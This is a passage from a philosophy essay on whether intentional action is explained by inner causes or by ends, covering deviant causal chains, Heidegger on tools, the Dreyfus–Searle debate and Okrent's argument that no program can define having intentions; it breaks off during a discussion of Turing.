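*What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* (Keil 2007) lists some other repairs that causalists have tried. One is to require that the mental state cause the movement immediately. This seems to exclude the climber, whose nervousness comes between his desire and his hand. But nerve signals come between a desire and a hand even when someone lets go on purpose, so we need to know which intermediate steps are acceptable. Another is to leave that question to science. Physiologists may well be able to describe the usual route from a person's intentions to her muscles, but their description wouldn't apply to a creature or a machine that was built differently.

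McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, proposes that deviant chains violate a general constraint on causes, due to Stephen Yablo. Roughly, a cause should include what made the difference to its effect and leave out what didn't. The climber's case might violate this constraint. If any frightening thought would have loosened his grip, it made no difference that this one was a wish to drop his partner. But a climber could be frightened by nothing except his own wish to let go. The content of the wish would then make a difference, yet he still wouldn't let go intentionally.

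The most promising repair to the causal theory is to require that the mental state continue to guide the movement. Someone who lets go on purpose can open her fingers slowly, and close them again if her partner shouts that he has found a foothold, whereas the climber's desire sets off a spasm and then has no further control over his hand. This requirement adds control by a mental state to the negative feedback described by Rosenblueth and his colleagues, and it has the same difficulty with movements that are too quick to correct, such as snapping one's fingers. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance but uses it against the causal theory, arguing that control is what identifies agency. Causalists can reply that guidance is itself a causal process.

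Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions. He still thought that intentional action involves nothing beyond beliefs, desires, actions and the relations between them, but he conceded that this doesn't give us a definition. This concedes a lot to Okrent, because a program that is to define what it is to have intentions has to specify the route from inner state to movement, and Davidson, the best-known defender of the causal theory, thought that nobody could say in general what makes a route the right one. Barry points out that causalists don't have to claim that they can. They can hold that every explanation of an action by its end is causal without holding that the notion of an end reduces to other notions.

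Barry also argues that deviance is as much a problem for teleologists as for causalists. In one of his cases, Robyn wants to get her cat off a windowsill and means to do it by waving a hand in its face. The thought of the cat's claws makes her hand shake, and the cat sees the shaking and jumps down. According to Barry, her goal explains what happened, but not in the way intentional action requires, so teleologists too need to say what the right way is.

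Teleologists can deny that the goal explains the shaking in their sense. Her hand shook because she was nervous, not in order to move the cat, and the cat's departure was a lucky result, like the neighbour's striking the pipe when planting a rose. Teleologists reject Barry's assumption that if an intention causes some behaviour, the agent's goal explains it. But their reply relies on "in order to", and they still have to say what makes it true that someone did one thing in order to do another.

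### Ends as the explanation

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting (quoted in Huoranszki 2023, *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*). For example, a man moves his finger to flip a switch, flips the switch to turn on the light, and turns on the light to light up the room. Each of these purposes answers the question "Why?" If he also alerts a prowler without knowing it, the question doesn't apply to that action.

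The answers put the man's actions in an order of means and ends, which we can describe without mentioning any event in his mind that caused them. However, people's answers can be mistaken or dishonest. The cyclist may tell his doctor that he cycles to lose weight, and the order of means and ends he describes will make sense even if that isn't why he cycles. We can use Anscombe's question to see what sort of explanation we are looking for, but not to determine what makes one such explanation true and another false.

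George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that the direction of behaviour towards an end doesn't reduce to anything causal. In a passage Barry quotes, Wilson says that a person who wants something has it as a potential objective, and that a belief about how to get it gives him a partial plan. If he then acts because he wants it, he acts in order to realise the objective by following the plan. In this account, beliefs and desires specify what the behaviour is for, and Wilson doesn't treat them as states that push the body into motion. Sehon says a teleological explanation cites the state of affairs the behaviour was directed towards, rather than an earlier state that caused it.

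Sehon decides which end someone is acting for by looking for the one that makes the most rational sense of the behaviour, including what the person would do in other circumstances. If the cyclist would go back to the bus as soon as it ran on time, and never picks the hilly route, he probably isn't cycling to lose weight. This method is sensible, but Davidson's challenge was about what we learn by using it, and a causalist will say that we learn which of the man's desires is causing him to cycle.

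Sehon also argues that if explanations of action were causal, everyday psychology would reduce to physical science. Stoutland disagrees in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. He thinks many everyday explanations of action are causal, but in a different sense from the explanations of physical science. If so, we don't have to choose between irreducible ends and causes of the kind that physicists study.

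A thought experiment by Alfred Mele seems to show that serving an end isn't enough to make a movement an intentional action, because the movement must also have the right causes. A man intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat. Unknown to him, Martians have shut down the parts of his brain that would control his limbs, and they use rays to move his body just as he intends to move it. It seems to him that he is climbing, and his movements are exactly those needed to get the hat. Yet he isn't acting, apparently because his intention doesn't cause his limbs to move.

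Sehon replies by asking what the body would have done if the man had changed his mind or noticed the hat lying on the grass. If the Martians are following a plan of their own, it would have gone on climbing, which is a good reason to deny that its movements were directed at his end. But if the Martians would have made his body do whatever he was set on doing, it is less clear that he is a puppet, because the rays are acting as a replacement for his nerves. The causalist will add that in this version his intentions do cause his movements, by way of the Martians.

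Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, judges the debate a stalemate, because causalists lack a causal notion of deviance and teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations. That trouble would be especially awkward for Okrent. If what the body would have done determines whether the man was acting for an end, a machine's program might determine whether the machine is too.

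Sehon could treat such facts merely as evidence about a person's ends, but we can then ask what they are evidence of. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sehon's later book *Free Will and Action Explanation* lists among the objections to his account that it doesn't say what makes teleological explanations true. He might reply that nothing further makes them true, and that it is a basic fact that some behaviour is directed at some end. This would protect Okrent's second step, though it leaves the "because" in Davidson's challenge unexplained. It is hard for causalists to press this objection strongly, since they can't explain "in the right way" in their own account.

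Rowland Stout accepts that actions have causes but gives priority to explanation by ends. *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991) argues that the most basic explanation of an action cites reasons outside the agent's mind, and that explanations in terms of the agent's psychological states depend on explanations of this kind. On this account, an action results from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever it is objectively rational to do. Suppose a man buys his friend lilies, which she likes, to cheer her up. If the process behind his choice would have led him to buy roses had she preferred them, it adapts to what there is reason to do.

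Stout's account answers Davidson better than Wilson's or Sehon's does, because it treats the "because" in explanations of action as causal. But it helps Okrent less, since a program could presumably run a process that adapts its results to a friend's taste in flowers. Okrent would have to show that no program can fully specify what is *rational*, and his argument about what a system should do is meant to show something like this.

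Huoranszki returns to Aristotle's final causes, the ends for the sake of which things happen. In Aristotle's example, a creditor goes to the market to sell tickets and happens to meet his debtor, who pays him back. The creditor had long wanted the money, but he didn't go to the market to get it. According to Huoranszki, behaviour is intentional only if it is not an accident in this sense. The end doesn't have to come about, so a final cause isn't a later event that acts backwards in time. The agent doesn't have to represent the end either. A spider can try to spin a web, yet Huoranszki finds it incredible that spiders represent their complex actions in advance.

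He argues that inner causes can't account for the difference between intentional and other behaviour. Suppose a patient knows that a neurologist is about to test his reflexes, and he wants his leg to rise when she taps his knee. She taps it and he moves his leg as he wanted, but he doesn't move it intentionally, because he doesn't move it for the sake of that result. If he had, the movement wouldn't have been the reflex he was hoping for. Adding an act of will doesn't help. A person wills to raise her leg, which means doing something for the sake of her leg's rising, so her act of will already involves the end it was supposed to explain.

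This is a good objection to the idea that any matching inner cause makes behaviour intentional. But someone who thinks intentional behaviour must be guided can answer that an intention only needs to represent the leg as raised. On this view, the behaviour is intentional because the representation keeps steering the leg until it is raised, whereas nothing steers the leg in the reflex.

Huoranszki also has to explain why some behavior that serves an end isn't intentional. A runner sweats to cool down, and her heart pumps to supply her cells with oxygen, but neither is intentional. He answers that a person who does something intentionally also *tries* to do it, and that trying means doing everything one can in the circumstances for the sake of that end. This doesn't obviously exclude a body that sweats as much as it can to cool down. Perhaps intentional action requires more than an end. Okrent's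 premise allows for that, because it is only that ends are necessary.

### Intentions without deeds, deeds without reasons

The man who decided on Monday to paint his door painted it on Saturday, but some intentions never lead to action. In Davidson's example, someone intends to build a squirrel house but never builds one, tries to, or does anything else with that intention. Okrent's premise would therefore be false if it meant that every intention comes with some behaviour directed at its end.

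Davidson himself found this case difficult. In 1963 he thought one could explain intending through acting with an intention, but he later came to regard intending as more basic. While someone writes the first letter of the word "action", he has an attitude towards writing the whole word, and it is hard to see how this differs from the intention he had a moment before he began. So it seems the same state can exist with or without the action.

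The premise survives if it is about the agent rather than each of his intentions. The man with the door regularly acts for ends, and he intends to do so again. A better counterexample would be something that has intentions but never acts for an end. Galen Strawson imagined creatures called the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and have beliefs, hopes and desires about the local weather. They are incapable of any behaviour and have no disposition to behave.

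Such creatures may not have intentions in the ordinary sense, since it is hard to see what they could be set on doing. But Okrent counts beliefs and hopes as intentions too, so if the Weather Watchers are possible, his premise is false as he means it. He could reply that nothing would make a creature's inner states *about* rain if they had no connection with anything it did. This reply is serious, but it depends on his view that the goal-directedness of behaviour comes before the content of mental states. A causalist who thinks that content comes from something else, such as the way the weather affects the creatures, has no reason to accept it. The premise seems most vulnerable at this point.

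Humming a tune is less of a problem. Someone may hum for no further reason, just as people cross their arms or fidget with a pen during a talk. Davidson held that when we say we did something "for no reason", we mean we had no reason besides wanting to do it. Anscombe allowed that her question applies even if the answer is "For no particular reason", but she thought such cases could occur only because people do have reasons in other cases. Huoranszki argues similarly that we can't imagine an agent who did everything only for its own sake, because one must understand doing one thing in order to do another before understanding doing something for no further end.

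Some intentional actions, such as humming a tune, may be aimless, so the premise should rest on the fact that the people who do them also act for ends. One could instead say that humming is its own end, since a woman who goes back to correct a wrong note, or picks up the tune again after an interruption, does so for the sake of humming it. But if every intentional action counts as its own end, it becomes trivial that intentional actions have ends.

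There are also purposive actions that aren't done for reasons the agent is aware of. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* describes a simplified version of a test by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which a rat has been pressing a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters give the rat an aversion to the solution by making it ill, then keep it away from sugar until it is back at the lever. At first it presses as vigorously as a rat that likes sugar. Once some solution arrives, the rat avoids it and soon stops pressing.

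Butterfill thinks this rat was acting for a purpose when it first pressed the lever, though the early pressing may look like habit. The rat still wanted the sugar because it hadn't yet found out that it disliked the taste. If the pressing had been controlled only by an association between lever and sugar, the aversion should have suppressed it from the start. Yet a rat probably can't think about its reasons *as* reasons. Butterfill concludes that the rat's action doesn't fit an account like Davidson's, which he takes to require that agents see the contents of their beliefs as reasons for what they do.

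Butterfill also gives an example that is a problem for teleologists. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Some teleologists, such as Ruth Millikan, hold that an agent's reasons are the conditions under which his action normally achieves its purpose, and on Millikan's view "normally" depends on how earlier actions succeeded. Such conditions always favour the action. But to see why Tom is irrational, we have to include Ayesha's dislike of bad driving among the considerations that should have guided him, and it counts against overtaking. Butterfill therefore proposes that there are two kinds of purposive action. The teleologist's model fits one kind, and the causalist's fits the other, in which the agent acts because he is aware of his reasons.

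If he is right, the two competing theories are partly about different things. Okrent's premise is fairly well supported, because both the rat and Tom act for an end. But the rat's case also suggests that acting for an end may require little. A machine that acted for ends only as the rat does would satisfy the premise, but it might not have intentions of the kind that Tom has.

### What each theory implies for a program

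Suppose a climbing robot is holding a second robot on a cable, and the first robot's program can store a goal and work out how to reach it. On the causal theory, the first robot may intend to drop the second if some inner state represents the second robot as dropped and makes the gripper open in the right way. For example, the program might plan the release, check that the ground below is clear, and open the gripper slowly while monitoring the cable. Davidson's climber lacked this kind of continued guidance.

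But suppose instead that storing the goal fills up the robot's memory. This triggers an error routine that restarts the motors, and the gripper falls open. The robot has followed its program, and the state that represents the load as dropped has caused it to drop the load. Yet the robot didn't drop the load intentionally, just as the climber didn't let go of his partner intentionally. So a causalist can't say that a machine's inner states cause its behaviour in the right way whenever they cause it according to the machine's program.

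The program at least determines which of the two routes the robot takes. If a causalist could say what makes the guided route the right one, a program could secure that part of having an intention. It is less clear that a program could also determine what the stored state represents. Davidson doesn't support the idea that it could, since he denied that strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

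For a teleologist, dropping the load was intentional only if the gripper opened *for the sake of* dropping it, and the inner state doesn't settle whether it did. Huoranszki observes that an alarm clock causes a sleeper to wake without acting. Giving the clock a stored description of a waking sleeper would not obviously change that. When the error routine opened the gripper, it did not open for the sake of dropping the load. Stout could say that it did in the guided release, provided that the process really adapts to what there is reason to do. Huoranszki could say so too if the robot was taking part in a process with that end, whether or not it represented the end. Wilson and Sehon would need to know whether the end explains the release or whether only the motors and stored symbols do.

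A causal explanation is always available for what a robot does. But one in terms of nerves and muscles is also always available when a person raises her arm, and teleologists don't conclude from this that she wasn't acting for an end.

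## Heidegger on tools, tasks and purposes

Several of Okrent's replies to his opponents depend on a view he takes from Heidegger, that the goal-directedness of behaviour is more basic than the content of mental states. On this view, a carpenter can have a house in mind because she is the sort of creature that works on things for ends. Most people would instead say that her work is directed at a house because she has a house in mind. Heidegger's argument for his view begins with the use of tools.

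### The hammer and the house

In *Being and Time* (first published in German in 1927), Heidegger (1962) claims that we encounter a hammer as what it is more by hammering with it than by staring at it. A carpenter uses the hammer to drive nails. The nails are for fastening boards, the boards are for the walls of a house, and the house is for sheltering people. If we ask why she is building it, she may answer that she is a carpenter and this is what carpenters do. Being a carpenter isn't for something else in the way that nails are for fastening boards. Heidegger calls such a way of being a "for-the-sake-of-which", and it gives the chain of tasks its point. A man building a home for his children might drive the same nails for the sake of being a father.

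The links in the chain also make each thing what it is. Nothing could be a hammer among people who had no nails and never fastened anything. Heidegger concludes that the network of uses comes before any single tool, and he calls the widest such network the world. In this sense, the carpenter's world is a network of uses rather than the collection of objects around her. A visitor who had never heard of building could see every object in her workshop and still not understand what they were for.

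The carpenter is *in* this world in the sense that she deals with things purposefully within the network, not in the sense that a nail is in a box. Heidegger's examples of such dealings include working on something, looking after something, giving up and letting something get lost. His term for this way of being is "being-in-the-world", and he calls an entity that has it "Dasein". Human beings are his example of Dasein, but the word means any entity that can have intentional states. He asks about the entity rather than about single thoughts because nobody can have just one intentional state, as the example of Jane and the gun showed.

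Heidegger's general word for the structure of Dasein is "care", which has little to do with worrying. His formula for it has three parts, which the carpenter illustrates. She is ahead of herself, because what she does now depends on the house she is working towards and on being a carpenter. She is already in a world, because the trade, its materials and its customs were in place when she started. And she is alongside things, because she is occupied with the nails and boards in front of her.

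On Okrent's reading of Heidegger, something is a hammer because people *should* use it for hammering. A hammer with a cracked handle is still a hammer even if it can't drive a nail, and a stone that can drive one isn't a hammer. A carpenter who wanted to stir paint with a hammer wouldn't make it a paint stirrer by wanting to. No particular person decreed how hammers should be used. The standard is social and anonymous, as when we say that one drives nails with a hammer and doesn't stir paint with it, and Heidegger calls it "the one".

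### A house that is never built

So far this is a description of ordinary life, and a defender of inner causes could accept most of it. Okrent finds in Heidegger a separate argument that ends come before mental content:

1. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist, so being about something isn't an ordinary relation between a thinker and a thing.
2. Saying that the thinker has an inner representation of the thing only renames the problem, because we then need to know how the representation can be about it.
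3. Work on real things can be directed at something that never comes to exist, such as a house that nobody finishes.
4. This is the only case in which we can begin to see how real relations to existing things add up to being directed at something that doesn't exist.
5. So we should understand all other intentional states through their relations to goal-directed action.

Step 1 rests on a contrast with relations like sitting. Nobody can sit on a chair that doesn't exist, but people hear voices when nobody is there. One might reply that seeing a chair is an ordinary relation to it, and that a hallucination only resembles seeing. This reply works less well for beliefs. If a fire destroys the carpenter's hammer overnight, she still seems to believe exactly what she did before, that it is on the bench.

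Heidegger also concludes from step 1 that intentional states can't belong to an ordinary thing. An ordinary thing has some properties by itself, such as a nail's shape, and others through relations to existing things, such as the nail's position in a board. Being directed at a missing hammer seems to be neither kind of property. But a glass is fragile even if it never breaks, so ordinary things also seem to have properties that point to what may never happen. The puzzle about missing objects is real, but it doesn't by itself require a special kind of entity.

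### Does representation only rename the problem?

The representational answer to the puzzle is that the carpenter stands in a real relation to something in her mind, which represents a possible house. Okrent objects that this answer depends entirely on the claim about representation, which nobody has explained. We don't know what makes one possible house the same as another, or what relation an item in the mind could have to either of them.

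An architect can draw a house that nobody ever builds, so it is possible to represent something that doesn't exist. But the example doesn't help much to explain how thoughts do this, because a drawing depends on people who know how to read it. If an inner drawing needed an inner reader, we would have to explain how the reader's thoughts were about houses.

Many philosophers have since tried to explain how something can represent without anyone to interpret it. One popular approach appeals to biological functions. A bee's sting has the function of stinging even if the bee never uses it, so a function can involve something that hasn't happened. Similarly, an inner state might represent a predator when none is nearby because its function is to prepare the animal for one. Such theories have their own problems, but they do more than restate the question. They are also partly consistent with Okrent's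 view, because they explain content by what something is for. But they assign the purpose to inner states, while Okrent begins with the behaviour of the whole agent.

The American philosopher John Searle avoids the objection differently. In *The Phenomenological Illusion* (2005), he counts anything that has conditions of satisfaction as a representation, so a representation need not be a picture or a sentence in the head. A belief's conditions of satisfaction are those under which it is true, and an intention's are those under which someone carries it out. On this definition, a carpenter who intends to build a house represents a house simply because her intention can succeed or fail, and there is no intermediate object to explain. Searle's answer that brains cause intentionality much as other organs cause digestion still doesn't explain why her intention has those conditions and not others.

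Okrent claims only that it is rational to look for another account until someone says what makes something a representation. This supports step 5 much less than a proof that representation fails would. One can also ask whether his alternative does better.

### Does action do any better?

Okrent proposes instead that a series of movements counts as an attempt to build a house if they fit in the right way with one another, with their surroundings and effects, and with society's norms for using tools to build houses. All of these exist even if the house is never built. If the carpenter dies after laying the floor, we can still tell from her materials and methods that she was building a house.

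The causal theory of action also needed the phrase "in the right way" and couldn't explain it. Okrent can't explain it either without using words like "for" and "should". He admits that the relations he relies on are teleological and normative, so he explains one kind of directedness by another that he finds easier to understand, and doesn't reduce directedness to anything simpler.

It is easier to understand in the case of a house, because building houses is an established practice. An inventor trying to build a perpetual-motion machine is a harder case. She works with real wheels and weights, but what she is trying to make can't exist. No practice lays down how to build one, and up to a point her movements would also suit somebody making an ornamental wheel. The natural way to tell the two apart is by what she thinks the wheel will do. Okrent could point instead to other behaviour, such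 as her disappointment when the wheel stops and her search for the source of friction. This may well be enough to show what she is doing. But a believer in representations will say that the behaviour is evidence of her idea, and step 3 alone doesn't show otherwise.

Step 5 extends the account from actions to every other intentional state. This works for some beliefs. When the carpenter reaches behind her for the hammer and her hand closes on nothing, we can tell what she believed by asking where the hammer would have to be for her reaching to make sense. It is much harder to see what action would give content to the belief that there is no largest prime number. Heidegger's likely answer is that such beliefs depend on language, and that using words is itself a skilled activity with standards of correct use. So his account needs those standards as well as the pursuit of goals, which may be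 why he insists on tools.

### The hunting tiger

Okrent notices that Heidegger discusses tool use where one would expect a theory of action. Heidegger implies that only a tool user can have intentions, yet a tiger hunting a deer is clearly engaged in goal-directed activity, and tigers don't typically use tools.

The puzzle about things that don't exist doesn't support this extra requirement. Suppose a tiger creeps towards a thicket where a deer was lying, but the deer has slipped away. The tiger is stalking something that isn't there, yet we can describe its behaviour in terms of real things, such as the cover it keeps to and the direction of the wind. Okrent explained the directedness of building a house in the same way, and if his explanation works for the carpenter, it should work for the tiger.

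Kelly (2005), in *Closing the Gap*, describes a similar case from the prey's side. A rabbit fleeing from a fox runs into a hole. Its running isn't a mere reflex, because escaping takes sensitivity to many aspects of the situation. But the rabbit doesn't experience the hole as having a certain size or the features of a good hiding place. Kelly says that the hole *affords* hiding, a term from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, and that the rabbit experiences the hole as drawing it in. He counts this as a genuinely intentional way of experiencing a thing, though it needs neither tools nor concepts.

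Okrent thinks Heidegger probably required tool use because he believed that full intentionality requires language, and that using words involves the same kind of standard as using tools. A tiger hunting a deer should wait until the deer is close, because if it springs too early it will go hungry. That "should" comes entirely from what the tiger is after. But a tool can be used wrongly even if the user gets what she is after. Okrent's example is someone who successfully uses a hammer as a paperweight but isn't using it as one should use a hammer.

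This isn't a very convincing case of doing something wrong. Searle contrasts hammers with money on this point, holding that only money involves obligations and rights. Words are a better example for Heidegger. Suppose a visitor wants salt and asks for it with the local word for sugar, but his host sees that he is eating soup and gives him the salt. The visitor has achieved his end but used the word incorrectly, which is a kind of mistake the tiger can't make.

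Even so, the example shows only that speakers are subject to a standard that tigers aren't. To conclude that the tiger lacks genuine intentionality, Heidegger also needs the premise that nothing without language has it, and the tiger's stalking is a reason to doubt that premise. Okrent later disagreed with Heidegger on this point, allowing in *Rational Animals* that some animals have beliefs and desires. It seems better to treat the pursuit of ends as the basic requirement for intentionality, and the correct use of tools and words as a requirement for the kind of intentions that people have.

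Searle also objects, more generally, that Heidegger gets the order backwards. He argues that a piece of wood and metal is a hammer only because people have given it that function, which they could do only because they already had intentionality. If so, using hammers as hammers can't be what makes intentionality possible. A follower of Heidegger can answer that neither came first, and that people acquired their tools, their standards and their more complicated intentions together. This answer is reasonable if the aim is to say what must be present whenever someone has such intentions, but it doesn't explain how creatures without such intentions could have started using tools correctly. The tiger example is again useful here, because it suggests what they might have started from.

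### Where the chain ends

Heidegger mostly avoids the ordinary words "goal" and "purpose", and readers disagree about how far a for-the-sake-of-which differs from a goal. One reading takes it to be the last and most general goal in a chain of work, the state of affairs that the whole chain is meant to produce. The main passage about the hammer gives this reading some support. There, hammering is for fastening, fastening is for protection against bad weather, and protection is for sheltering Dasein, and shelter seems to be a state one can achieve.

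But Heidegger then immediately describes shelter as a possibility of Dasein's being, and William Blattner, among others, holds that such a possibility isn't a goal that anyone could reach. A person can finish a house or pass a carpentry exam but can't finish being a carpenter, because that consists in continuing to work, and to understand oneself, as a carpenter. A woman who passed the exam and never touched a tool again would have reached a goal without being a carpenter in this sense. On Blattner's reading, then, the chain of tasks ends in a way of life that is never complete while the person is living it.

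The difference matters when describing ends formally. Usually, one specifies a set of target states, G, and says that the system has achieved its end when it is in one of them. This works for the house, where G contains the states in which the house is standing. The machine in the corridor that corrected its course by feedback also had such a target and stopped when its distance from the coin was zero. The description doesn't work for being a carpenter, because a carpenter's work doesn't reduce a distance between her and being a carpenter to zero.

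If we instead treat being a carpenter as a condition to maintain, as a thermostat maintains a temperature, it is hard to say what that condition is. A carpenter can go a whole winter without work and still be a carpenter. A man with a licence and a full order book may have stopped being one in Heidegger's sense because he now does it all for the sake of becoming a politician, even though what he does on a given afternoon might look the same.

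A more promising description would specify which histories of a person's life, rather than which momentary states, count as being a carpenter. Blattner's reading does not rule this out. But someone would have to choose those histories, and the obvious criterion, that the person works as a carpenter should, relies on the social standard again.

Blattner's reading also complicates Okrent's remark that one can act for an end that never comes about. The remark is true of the house, which the carpenter may never finish. It doesn't apply in the same way to being a carpenter, which was never going to be an outcome of the work. Target states may therefore work well for the tasks within a chain and still leave out what those tasks are for the sake of.

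It is less clear that every chain ends in a way of being. Someone who hammers down a protruding nail so that nobody trips over it seems to have finished once the nail is flat. We could add that he did it for the sake of being a good neighbour. But if we can always add something like this, whatever the person is like, adding it does little to explain why he did it.

### Must a tennis player represent the stroke?

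Okrent argues that goal-directed action comes before mental representation. Hubert Dreyfus made the stronger claim that much skilled action involves no representation at all. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he says existential phenomenologists (philosophers who start from a description of lived experience) hold that one can explain learning and skilful action without representations in the mind or brain. His main opponent on this was Searle.

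On Searle's account, people act intentionally only when a mental state represents what they are aiming at and causes their movement. Gehrman and Schwenkler's *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* describes two cases Searle used to show that the mental state and the movement are distinct. A man with his eyes closed and his arm anaesthetised and held down may think he is raising it when it hasn't moved. And if a surgeon stimulates the part of a patient's brain that controls movement, the patient's arm can go up without his having any sense of raising it.

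Dreyfus replied that such cases are unusual and reveal little about ordinary activity. People drive to work, roll over in bed and gesture as they talk without any experience of aiming at a result or causing their movements. He liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment later. In Dreyfus's view, a tennis player mid-rally feels that something is slightly off, and her body moves to reduce the tension. She doesn't compare her stroke with an idea of the stroke she wants, and she couldn't have said beforehand what the right position would be. *Skillful Coping*, a collection of his essays, describes such people as seeking a "maximal grip" on their situation, guided by a sense of what would be an improvement.

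This is a good reason to doubt that skilled people constantly consult a picture of their goal. They can say what they are doing if asked, but Kelly warns against inferring that the intention was explicit all along. In the same way, a child might wrongly infer that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time he looks.

Searle's best reply is that an activity needs only conditions of satisfaction to be a representation in his sense, and that he makes no claim about pictures or what the player experiences. A player trying to improve her stroke can succeed or fail, so her activity has such conditions. She doesn't need to know in advance what the perfect stroke will feel like, since the condition may just be that this stroke is better than the last. Searle also compares walking to the door without thinking about it with concentrating on every step. The two feel very different,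 but they have the same conditions of success.

Masís, in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, recounts how Dreyfus and Searle disagree about people in a lift who move to a comfortable distance from each other without thinking. Dreyfus says they don't intend to. Searle grants that they didn't plan the movement and may not notice it, but thinks it is obviously intentional, unlike contractions of the gut.

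Searle seems to be right that absorbed action has conditions of success, and Dreyfus's talk of improvement presupposes them. But this doesn't establish Searle's further claim that a mental state causes the player's arm to move. If "representation" means only that something can succeed or fail, the player can represent her goal without such a state causing her movement. Heidegger could accept that her stroke has conditions of success and say that they belong to the stroke itself, as part of a purposeful activity, rather than to a mental state that causes it.

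Kelly thinks both men miss something. When he walks along deep in conversation and reaches for a doorknob, his hand takes the right shape without his noticing. We could say that his reaching represents the knob as having a certain shape, and that it goes wrong if the knob has another. Kelly thinks this account is a start but treats reaching too much like describing. The knob seems to call for a certain grip, and the shape of his hand is right or wrong as a response to that call. He sees no reason in principle why a logical analysis like Searle's couldn't be extended to cover this.

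Dreyfus also has a difficulty. If the situation simply draws the action out of the player, she starts to resemble an iron filing near a magnet. Heidegger, at least, didn't think of skilled people in that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger* quotes a passage in which he writes that using and handling equipment has its own kind of sight.

Gehrman and Schwenkler try to help Dreyfus with the example of a driver. On Monday she drives to work smoothly, absorbed in the road and the gears. On Tuesday she is absorbed in an argument with her spouse by text message. She grinds the gears, and when she arrives at work she remembers that she should have gone to an appointment across town. They argue that Monday's drive is skilled intentional action and Tuesday's isn't, and that anyone can tell the two apart from inside or outside the car. The example distinguishes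 good driving from bad, but on Tuesday she still stopped at the lights, took the correct turnings and got to the office, so her driving seems to have had a purpose even though her mind was elsewhere. The differences between the two drives therefore don't settle whether each had a purpose.

It is also doubtful that Heidegger held the view Dreyfus drew from him. Mabaquiao (2009), in *A Review of Dreyfus on Heidegger's Critique of Husserl's Intentionality*, disputes the claim that Heidegger ranked unconscious actions above conscious ones. *Representational and Nonrepresentational Intentionality* attributes to him a milder view, that there are several forms of intentionality and the representational form rests on more basic ones. Okrent's argument about the unfinished house needs only this milder view. It would still hold if every tennis player represented every stroke, provided that the representing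 depended in the end on acting for ends.

Okrent also thinks that describing experience, however carefully, can't settle what intentionality requires. It could if all intentional states were conscious and people couldn't be mistaken about their own consciousness. But people seem to have beliefs and desires that influence what they do without their knowing it. And although people used to explain chess-playing by mental states, machines can play adequately by following formal rules, and they clearly have nothing like our conscious states. So Bird may have represented a goal when he passed the ball even if he noticed none, and a lecturer's vivid sense of what she is trying to say doesn't show that a representation directs her speech. Searle makes a similar point when he accuses phenomenologists of treating whatever is missing from experience as unreal. Okrent therefore bases Heidegger's case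 on the puzzle about things that don't exist, which arises regardless of what it feels like to think about them.

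## What a system will do and what it should do

Because ends differ from outcomes, a record of a system's behaviour doesn't determine its ends. But a program covers far more than any record, and Okrent has another argument that applies to programs themselves. An instruction in a program determines what a machine will do next, while a rule of chess determines what a player should do, even if she does something else. Okrent thinks that having intentions involves rules like those of chess, and that no set of instructions can replace them.

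### The toddler, the program and the player

In chess, a bishop may move only diagonally. A toddler who slides a bishop along a diagonal conforms to this rule, but she doesn't know the rule, and her next push may break it.

A chess program conforms to the rule that bishops move diagonally because its mechanism implements that rule. Before choosing a move, it lists the possible ones, and its instructions for making the list allow a bishop only diagonal moves. So it would move the bishop diagonally from any other square too. A rule-governed input-output system follows its rules in this sense.

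Suppose a club player sets her bishop down one file too far across. Her opponent doesn't notice, but the player soon does, and she apologises and puts the bishop back. Her move didn't conform to the rule, yet the rule governs her play in a way that it doesn't govern the toddler's. She took the move back because she accepts the rule as binding.

Taking a move back doesn't prove that someone accepts a rule, though. Many chess programs try a move on an internal board, test whether it leaves their own king open to capture, and undo it if it does. If a programmer had written the test backwards, the program would undo the legal moves and keep the illegal ones. A player who had learned the rules wrong might also take back legal moves. But she would be making mistakes, because she is trying to play chess, and she would want someone to correct her. It is harder to say whether the program would be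 making mistakes or only the programmer had made one.

### From "will" to "should"

Okrent's argument runs as follows:

1. Something has intentions only if, in general, it does what it should do because it should do it.
2. A program specifies what a system will do.
3. No rules about what a system will do can capture what it should do.
4. So no program defines what it is to have intentions.

In step 1, "in general" allows for mistakes, and "because" excludes anyone who does the right thing by luck, like the toddler. Okrent takes this step from Heidegger, who was thinking of tools. An observer who kept a log of the hammer that serves as a paperweight could predict where it will be tomorrow, but couldn't learn from the log that one shouldn't use a hammer that way.

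The case of the hunting tiger cast doubt on the idea that intentions require tools, but the argument doesn't need that idea. Ordinary beliefs and desires already involve a "should", as Okrent explains in discussing Davidson. Suppose a woman wants more light and flips the switch by the door, not knowing that an electrician has connected it to the fan. Given what she wants, she should have used another switch because of how the room is wired, but she did what she should in light of what she believes. On this account, the content of her belief is roughly what would have to be true for her action to have been right. This "should" depends on her end, not on any custom about switches.

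Step 3 is plausible because a norm stays in force when people break it. A chemist would have to revise a law if iron didn't rust when the law predicted it would, but the norm for fathers doesn't change when a man neglects his children; he is just a bad father. Okrent makes this point about parents in a later paper, *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, and adds that a community can have ideals that hardly anyone in it lives up to. So someone who knew everything the people in a town were going to do couldn't infer what they should do from how often they do it.

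This isn't quite enough for Okrent's conclusion. He says one can't translate "should" into "will". But Putnam's example of temperature showed that one can say what something is without translating the word for it. To rule out a definition of that kind, Okrent needs systems that would do exactly the same things in all circumstances but differ in what they should do.

### Conduct and behaviour

Turing discussed a related argument, that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation. A driver might have a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones, but a fault could turn both on at once. Stopping may be safest, but it could lead to another difficulty later. Turing agreed that writing rules for every situation seems impossible.

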